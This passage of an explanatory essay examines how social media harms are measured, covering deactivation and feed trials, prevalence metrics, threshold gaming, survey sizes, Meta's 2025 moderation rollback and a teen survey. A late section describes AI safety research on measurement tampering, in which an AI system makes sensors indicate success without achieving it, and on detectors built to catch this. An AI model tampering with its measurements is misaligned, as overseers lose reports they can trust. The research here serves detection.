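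The experiments on attitudes and on single tweets have similar limits. Milli and colleagues could reliably detect a difference in preference of about 0.07 standard deviations for all tweets, but for political tweets the difference had to be at least 0.18. In Stray and colleagues' trial, the 1.5-degree change in feelings about the parties falls just short of statistical significance on its own, but the combined index, which adds a question about having friends in the other party, passes the usual threshold.

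A null result can also be consistent with effects that matter. The lower end of the range for the five new rankings is −0.04. Suppose that wellbeing follows a normal distribution, that 10% of users are depressed enough to need help, and that a new ranking lowers everyone's wellbeing by 0.04 standard deviations. The share who need help would then rise to about 10.7%, which is about 700,000 more people among 100 million users.

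The findings of harm and the null findings are mostly compatible. Leaving Facebook for five weeks probably makes adults feel slightly better, and leaving Instagram may do the same. No experiment here shows that changing the ranking improves general wellbeing, but the one large trial that tested this affected only a few minutes of people's day. The trials in which beliefs stayed the same are evidence about beliefs, not wellbeing. The claim that hiding toxic posts makes people feel worse needs to be tested in a larger trial before any platform relies on it.

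### Time, self-report and dropout

Six months is long for an experiment of this kind, as most of the others lasted six weeks or less. Habits, friendships and sleep may take much longer than that to change, so a short trial can miss a harm that builds up slowly. It can also pick up a benefit that wouldn't last, such as the novelty of a week without Instagram.

All of these experiments also measure wellbeing by self-report, which people's expectations can influence. In a deactivation trial, people know what has changed and may have read that it is good for them. Experiments that alter feeds are less exposed to this problem because the change can be hard to notice. In the toxic-content trial, people with the filter were no more likely than the others to say that their social media experience had changed, so their expectations are unlikely to explain why they felt worse.

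Dropout is a bigger problem for the extensions. Only 48% of the people who enrolled in the toxic-content trial are in its main analysis. If hiding toxic posts improved the mental health of the missing 52% by about 0.14 standard deviations, the average effect on everyone who enrolled would be zero. The researchers found no sign that people with the filter dropped out at a different rate, which makes that possibility less likely but doesn't rule it out.

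By the same calculation, missing responses are much less likely to overturn the Facebook result. About 10% of participants missed the final survey, so leaving Facebook would have had to lower their wellbeing by about half a standard deviation to cancel the benefit to everyone else. That harm would be nearly twice as large as the benefit of a typical psychological intervention.

Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users, but fewer than one in 500 ended up in the main sample. Participants had to be willing to give up Facebook for $25 a week, which presumably excluded many of the people who value it most, and weighting can't fully correct for that.

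### When everyone else stays on the app

All of these trials changed the app for scattered individuals. Suppose the girl from the school bus joins a deactivation trial. Her classmates go on making plans in the group chat, and she hears about the party on Monday. If the whole class left, they would have to make their plans somewhere else. With invented scores for her wellbeing out of 10, the four possibilities might look like this:

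| | Classmates stay | Classmates leave |
|---|---|---|
| She stays | 5 | 4 |
| She leaves | 3 | 7 |

Suppose a student rates her wellbeing at 5 when she and her classmates all use an app. Her rating would fall to 3 in a trial that removed only her from the app, but rise to 7 in a trial that removed the whole class. Both results would be correct, but a school considering a ban would need the second, because a ban would apply to the whole class.

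Participants in the toxic-content trial may have felt lonely because everyone else could still see the arguments that the extension hid from them. If a platform hid the same posts from all its users, nobody would be left out, and the loneliness might disappear, or people might miss the arguments just as much.

Peer effects can also hide a benefit. If a new ranking makes the users who get it kinder, their friends in the control group receive kinder comments too, and the difference between the groups shrinks. Instagram's 2021 holdout had the same weakness.

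The closest thing to a group experiment was an unplanned one, Facebook's gradual opening to American colleges in 2004 and 2005. The economists Braghieri, Levy and Makarin compared campuses that already had Facebook with campuses still waiting, and found that its arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. That is about 40% larger than the benefit people got from quitting Facebook on their own in 2020, which would make sense if part of the harm came from other people using it. But students may also be more vulnerable than other adults, and Allcott and colleagues point out that Facebook was then a very different product, without a news feed.

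A proper test would change the app for whole schools chosen at random. Suppose researchers surveyed 100 pupils in each school, and 2% of the variation in wellbeing was between schools. To detect an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, they would need about 19,000 pupils in each group, three times as many as in a trial that assigned pupils individually. They would have to persuade roughly 380 schools to take part, half of which would change the app.

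## How can a worsening feed be detected when its scores look good?

A randomised trial of hundreds of schools would be expensive, but cheaper methods can check whether a feed is getting worse. Each compares a score with something that the people trying to improve the score don't control.

| Test | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders judge a fresh random sample of views | Harmful posts that the company's classifiers and reviewers overlook | Harm that the rules don't cover |
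| Reviewers label old and new samples under both the old and new policies | A figure that improved because the rules or the reviewers changed | Old posts that no longer exist |
| Analysts look for posts bunched just below a score threshold | People who adjust posts until they pass | Posts that pass easily |
| The company keeps a long-running holdout | Damage too slow or too small to show up in tests of single changes | Damage that reaches both groups |
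| Researchers survey users repeatedly | Harm that breaks no rule | Small changes, if few people answer |
| Analysts watch neighbouring categories and parts of the app | Harm that has moved | Harm that has moved somewhere nobody looks |

Outsiders can run the first test only if they can sample complete viewing logs. Pinterest separates its labelling from enforcement, but it runs both. Companies also resist requests for much less data than complete logs. Hutchinson reports in *Social media platforms resist U.K. safety disclosures* (2026) that Meta, TikTok and X were challenging Ofcom's requests for detailed moderation metrics in October 2026.

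### Judging old posts by new rules

Even an honest sample can mislead if the rules change before the next one. Suppose a company labels a sample of views in 2024, relaxes its hate speech policy in 2025 and labels another sample in 2026. If it has kept both samples, the same reviewers can label each of them under both policies:

| | Prevalence under the old policy | Prevalence under the new policy |
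|---|---|---|
| 2024 sample | 0.10% | 0.06% |
| 2026 sample | 0.15% | 0.09% |

The company would have published 0.10% and then 0.09%, which looks like a slight improvement. Under either policy, however, prevalence rose by half.

According to Dobi and colleagues, Pinterest records which version of the policy, instructions and model produced each label, and periodically relabels old samples so that its figures stay comparable. Relabelling works less well if the company has deleted old posts for privacy reasons. Reviewers in 2026 may also recognise coded insults that reviewers in 2024 did not understand.

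Pinterest treats a sudden rise in prevalence as suspect until specialists have checked it, because false positives tend to inflate figures for rare violations. Sudden falls deserve the same suspicion. Suppose half of a company's weekly figures are 10% too high and half are 10% too low. If staff correct only the high ones, the average will be 5% too low.

Pinterest also alerts an employee when the prevalence of violations shifts by more than the smallest weekly change it can reliably detect. An alarm like this can miss a slow rise. If prevalence rose by 2% every week, an alarm set at 6% would never go off, although prevalence would nearly triple in a year. Comparing each week with the same week a year earlier would catch the rise.

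### Posts just below the threshold

If a platform removes every post that scores 0.80 or more, some people will reword their posts until they get through, and many of those posts will end up just below 0.80. Suppose analysts expect about 1,000 posts in each band of 0.02 around the threshold. If they find 1,600 between 0.78 and 0.80 and 450 between 0.80 and 0.82, people have probably been adjusting their posts.

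The analysts have to use the scores that posts received on upload, because enforcement will have removed the posts in the upper band from the site. They can confirm their suspicion by moving the threshold to 0.85 and checking whether the cluster moves with it.

This test catches people who lower a post's score just enough to pass. It misses a spammer whose trick lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.1, and a recommender system that always picks the lowest-scoring version of a post, since nothing makes it stop just below the threshold.

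### Slow damage and harm that moves

Suppose a company makes ten changes to its ranking in a year, and each lowers users' satisfaction by 0.02 standard deviations. Detecting one change would take about 39,000 survey answers in each group. If the effects add up, comparing users of the current feed with a holdout group that received none of the changes would take about 400 in each group.

Researchers could save money by estimating harm in each group from classifier scores instead. Dobi and colleagues describe a version of this for experiments. Analysts use a labelled sample to find how often posts with a given score are violations, then apply those rates to much larger logs. But a new ranking that favoured harmful posts with low scores would look safe, so researchers also need some fresh labels from each group.

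To find harm that has moved, Pinterest can break down a single sample by country, age of the post and where people saw it. If violations fell in the home feed and rose in search results, the overall figure might not change, but the breakdown would show the shift. No sample of public posts can show that abuse has moved into private messages. To detect that, a company has to ask people where their bad experiences happened, as Instagram did in its BEEF survey.

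### How many people a survey needs

Suppose 10% of users have a bad experience in a given week, and a company wants to detect a change of one percentage point. The number of respondents it needs in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

where p is the starting rate and d is the change. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. With p = 0.10 and d = 0.01,

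n = 7.84 × 0.18 ÷ 0.0001 ≈ 14,000

The groups could be a holdout and everyone else, or this year's respondents and last year's. At a response rate of 5%, the company would have to invite about 280,000 people per group. Detecting a change of half a point would take four times as many.

Surveying the same people twice requires fewer participants. If the correlation between their answers in the two surveys is 0.5, about 7,000 people are enough.

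Tracking more harms requires a larger survey. A company that tests 22 separate issues at the 5% level should expect about one false alarm per survey even if nothing has changed. The simplest correction for this raises the required sample to about 27,000 respondents per group.

Even a sample this large does nothing about the bias that missing answers can cause.

### Facebook after January 2025

In January 2025, Meta loosened its speech rules, cut back automated enforcement and began recommending more political content. According to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*, Meta's systems automatically removed 17.2 million posts and comments in the six months after the change, down from 35 million in the six months before. User reports rose only from 3 million to 3.5 million.

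Meta said in May 2025 that the changes had made little difference. Campaign groups that had surveyed users replied that this did not reflect people's experiences, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Harmful content surges on Meta platforms after policy rollbacks, report says*. A Meta spokesperson later said the prevalence of hate speech had remained stable throughout 2025.

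In June 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that campaigns against online abuse, published very different findings. It collected nearly 8 million Facebook comments directed at 100 members of the US House of Representatives, 50 from each party, and used two OpenAI language models to identify abuse. It compared the six months before the change with the six months after. The last two columns of the table adjust for the growth in total comments, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million.

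| | Number before | Number after | Per 10,000 comments before | Per 10,000 comments after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats of violence | 1,800 | 7,600 | 8 | 14 |
| Hate | 6,900 | 30,000 | 31 | 54 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 71 | 71 |

Threats and hate both more than quadrupled in number, but rose only about 70% per comment. Bullying per comment didn't increase. So the growth in comments accounts for more of the headline increase than any change in how abusive the average comment was.

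The counts still matter. The average lawmaker in the sample received 18 threats in the first period and 76 in the second, and a rise in the number of polite comments doesn't make up for that. Meta's decision to recommend more politics may also have caused some of the growth.

It is harder to say how much of the increase was due to Meta. The first period included a presidential election and the second included the start of a new administration, so people might have become angrier at politicians whatever Meta did. Looking at comments directed at the same lawmakers on a platform that had not changed its rules would have helped separate these effects from Meta's. If CCDH collected all the comments at once, people had also had more time to delete the older ones, which would exaggerate the rise.

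Ynetnews reported that the classifications were about 79% accurate. That figure can't apply to all 2.2 million comments, because it would mean about 460,000 mistakes, and CCDH counted only about 24,000 abusive comments in the first period. It may mean that 79% of the flagged comments were abusive. If so, and if the models missed the same share of hate in both periods, errors could explain the whole rise in hate per comment only if that 79% had dropped to about 46% after the change, which seems unlikely.

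Meta's claim and CCDH's could both be true, because Meta's figure covers views of everything on Facebook. If comments directed at these lawmakers made up one in 1,000 views before the change and 2.5 in 1,000 afterwards, the extra hate would raise Facebook's overall prevalence by about 0.001 percentage points, a tenth of the width of the ranges Meta usually publishes.

The looser rules may also have kept Meta's figure down, because comments that Meta now permits no longer count toward it. CCDH's comparison avoids that problem if its models used the same definition of abuse for both periods. Meta could settle much of the argument by having independent reviewers label its prevalence samples from 2024 and 2025 under both sets of rules.

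Meta had received examples of the abusive comments before CCDH published its report, and many of them disappeared shortly beforehand. Removing them was presumably right, but anyone who later checked only those examples would have concluded that Meta had dealt with the problem.

An earlier count by ADL, which campaigns against antisemitism, had a weaker baseline. ADL collected 337,763 comments from the Facebook pages of 30 Jewish members of Congress between 1 January and 7 April 2025, but Meta announced its changes on 7 January, so the baseline covered less than a week. ADL scored the comments with its own antisemitism classifier and with Perspective, which usually misclassified condemnations of hate as hate in HateCheck's tests. Meta has rejected claims that its changes increased antisemitic content, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in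 antisemitic content*.

### A survey of teenagers that no platform runs

Surveying users does not depend on Meta's rules or CCDH's classifiers. *What if Social Media Companies Competed on Safety, Like Car Companies?* (Haidt, Hancock and Lim, 2026) calls for an independent, regular survey of what American teenagers experience on each platform, building on Meta's internal one. Jonathan Haidt and Jeff Hancock have argued for years about how much social media harms teenagers. Haidt considers it one of the two main causes of a mental health crisis, while Hancock considers it one factor among many. Their agreement on how to measure the harms is more reassuring because they disagree about how large those harms are.

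Researchers from Stanford, New York University and the University of Southern California (USC) published the first results in *JAMA Pediatrics* in September 2026. According to *Risks faced by teens online vary by platform, study shows* (Medzerian, 2026), 472 teenagers aged 13 to 17 from a USC survey panel answered questions about 20 platforms, including email and text messaging.

*Measurement of American adolescents’ experiences of online harms* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes what appears to be an earlier version of the analysis, with 482 teenagers who answered between February and December 2025. Of these, 29.6% had experienced harassment in the previous four weeks, online or offline. Online, 13.5% had encountered unwanted sexual images and 10.5% violent images, compared with 2.0% and 1.6% offline. Among TikTok users, 42.8% said TikTok had disrupted their sleep, while 28.3% of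 Instagram users said this of Instagram and 0.6% of email users said it of email.

The final study found that unwanted contact and sexual advances were most common on Snapchat, while disturbing images and posts that made teenagers feel worse about themselves tended to be more common on Instagram. More teenagers reported being bullied in person than on any single platform. Dolan (2026) reports in *Negative feelings about life are more common among teens on Instagram* that bullying was about as common online as in person. The two findings are consistent if the online figure combines all the platforms.

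A separate survey from autumn 2025, Pew Research Center's *Teens’ Experiences on TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat* (2026), supports part of this ranking. About three in ten Snapchat users said they had encountered some form of harassment there, compared with about one in five on Instagram and on TikTok, according to PetaPixel's *Teenagers in the US Say Social Media Isn’t Particularly Harming Them* (2026).

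The ranking does not show which platform causes the most harm per hour of use, since people who spend three hours a day on an app have more time to see something awful than people who spend twenty minutes. Different platforms also attract different teenagers. The sleep figures depend on teenagers' own judgement of what kept them awake. One of the researchers, Ravi Iyer, was an expert witness in a trial against Meta, though this doesn't affect the arithmetic.

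The sample is also too small to detect most changes. If 10% of teenagers reported a harm this year, a second survey of 472 different teenagers could reliably detect a rise only if the rate reached about 16%. If half of each sample used a particular platform, the rate among its users would have to reach about 19%. Surveying the same teenagers again would help, but the survey would still need to be many times larger to show that one company's feed had become slightly worse.

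We can't calculate a trend by comparing these results with Instagram's from 2021 either, because the questions were worded differently and BEEF covered one week while the new survey covered four. A weekly rate of 10% stays at 10% over four weeks if the same people are affected every time, but becomes 34% if everyone has the same independent chance each week.

### When the survey becomes the target

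Haidt and colleagues hope that published results will make platforms compete on safety, as crash ratings did for cars. But carmakers have also targeted those ratings. In 2016, the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had all earned its top rating in a driver's-side crash. Only one performed well enough to earn the top rating again. Drivers were safer, but most of the manufacturers had done less to protect front passengers.

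A survey of harms could have the same effect. If researchers ask about violent images but not about gambling, a platform that wants a better result has a reason to limit the images but not the gambling. Changing some of the questions each year would help, as would asking teenagers to describe anything else that upset them.

In-app surveys are easier to game because the company decides who sees the question and when. A team could get more cheerful answers by asking people how they feel only after short sessions in which they had messaged friends. If the company also trains its ranking to maximise predicted survey answers, the ranking will select posts whose ratings the prediction model overestimates. To measure the real effect, the company should keep a random group's answers out of the training data.

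An outside panel is harder to game because the platform doesn't know which few hundred teenagers are in it, so it can't clean up only their feeds. But the panel's results can still mislead if unhappy people leave the platform. Suppose 20 of a platform's 100 users have bad experiences, and ten of them delete the app. The rate among the remaining users falls from 20% to about 11%, although nobody's experience on the app has improved. Researchers can detect this by following the same people over time and continuing to survey those who leave.

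### Several measurements that fail together

AI safety researchers study a related problem called measurement tampering, in which an AI system makes several sensors indicate success without achieving it. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger et al., 2023) introduces four text data sets for testing ways to detect it. In one, sensors guard a diamond. If the sensors disagree, something is obviously wrong. Tampering is harder to detect when they all indicate that the diamond is safe, because either it is there or something has fooled them all.

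Their detectors start with examples in which nobody has tampered with the sensors, then look for signs that later good readings have a different cause. The best methods beat simple baselines on most of the data sets but still made avoidable mistakes. In 2025, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose tested related methods, which look for unusual activity inside a language model, and found that none worked for all models and tasks.

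Several measurements on a social media platform can be wrong in the same way without any tampering. Suppose a company uses the same language model to remove abuse, label its prevalence samples and review user reports. If people replace older insults with a new one that the model doesn't understand, confirmed reports and measured prevalence could both fall even though the abuse continues. A survey of users would probably still show the abuse, because the people receiving the insult know what it means.

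Auditors can borrow the idea of checking why a score is good. If prevalence has fallen, they can find out which posts account for the fall. The improvement is probably real if people no longer see those posts, but not if they still see similar posts that reviewers now label harmless. However, auditors seldom have anything like Roger and colleagues' clean examples, because perhaps no one has ever measured the harm correctly.

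### Declines that none of these tests would catch

People can get used to a worse feed. Someone who sees cruel comments every day may stop thinking of them as bad experiences, and the rate of bad experiences reported in surveys will then fall. Reviewers can relabel a post from 2020, but surveys can't measure how a user in 2020 would have felt about today's feed.

A holdout can't reveal damage that reaches everyone. If creators learn to make angrier videos because most users' feeds promote such videos, people in the holdout will see angrier videos too. Surveys can detect such a change, but only if they began before it did and users recognise the harm. A man who has gradually stopped seeing his friends might not have noticed, or might not blame an app.

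Surveys of any practical size miss very rare harms. If something terrible happens to one user in 100,000 during the period a survey covers, a sample of 14,000 people has about an 87% chance of including no one affected.

Finally, every test in the table starts with the platform's posts or its users, so the tests can miss harm to people without accounts. Suppose the girl asleep on the school bus had never joined the app. She would not add a view, a report or a survey answer, and the classmates who laughed at her photo could truthfully say they had a good week.
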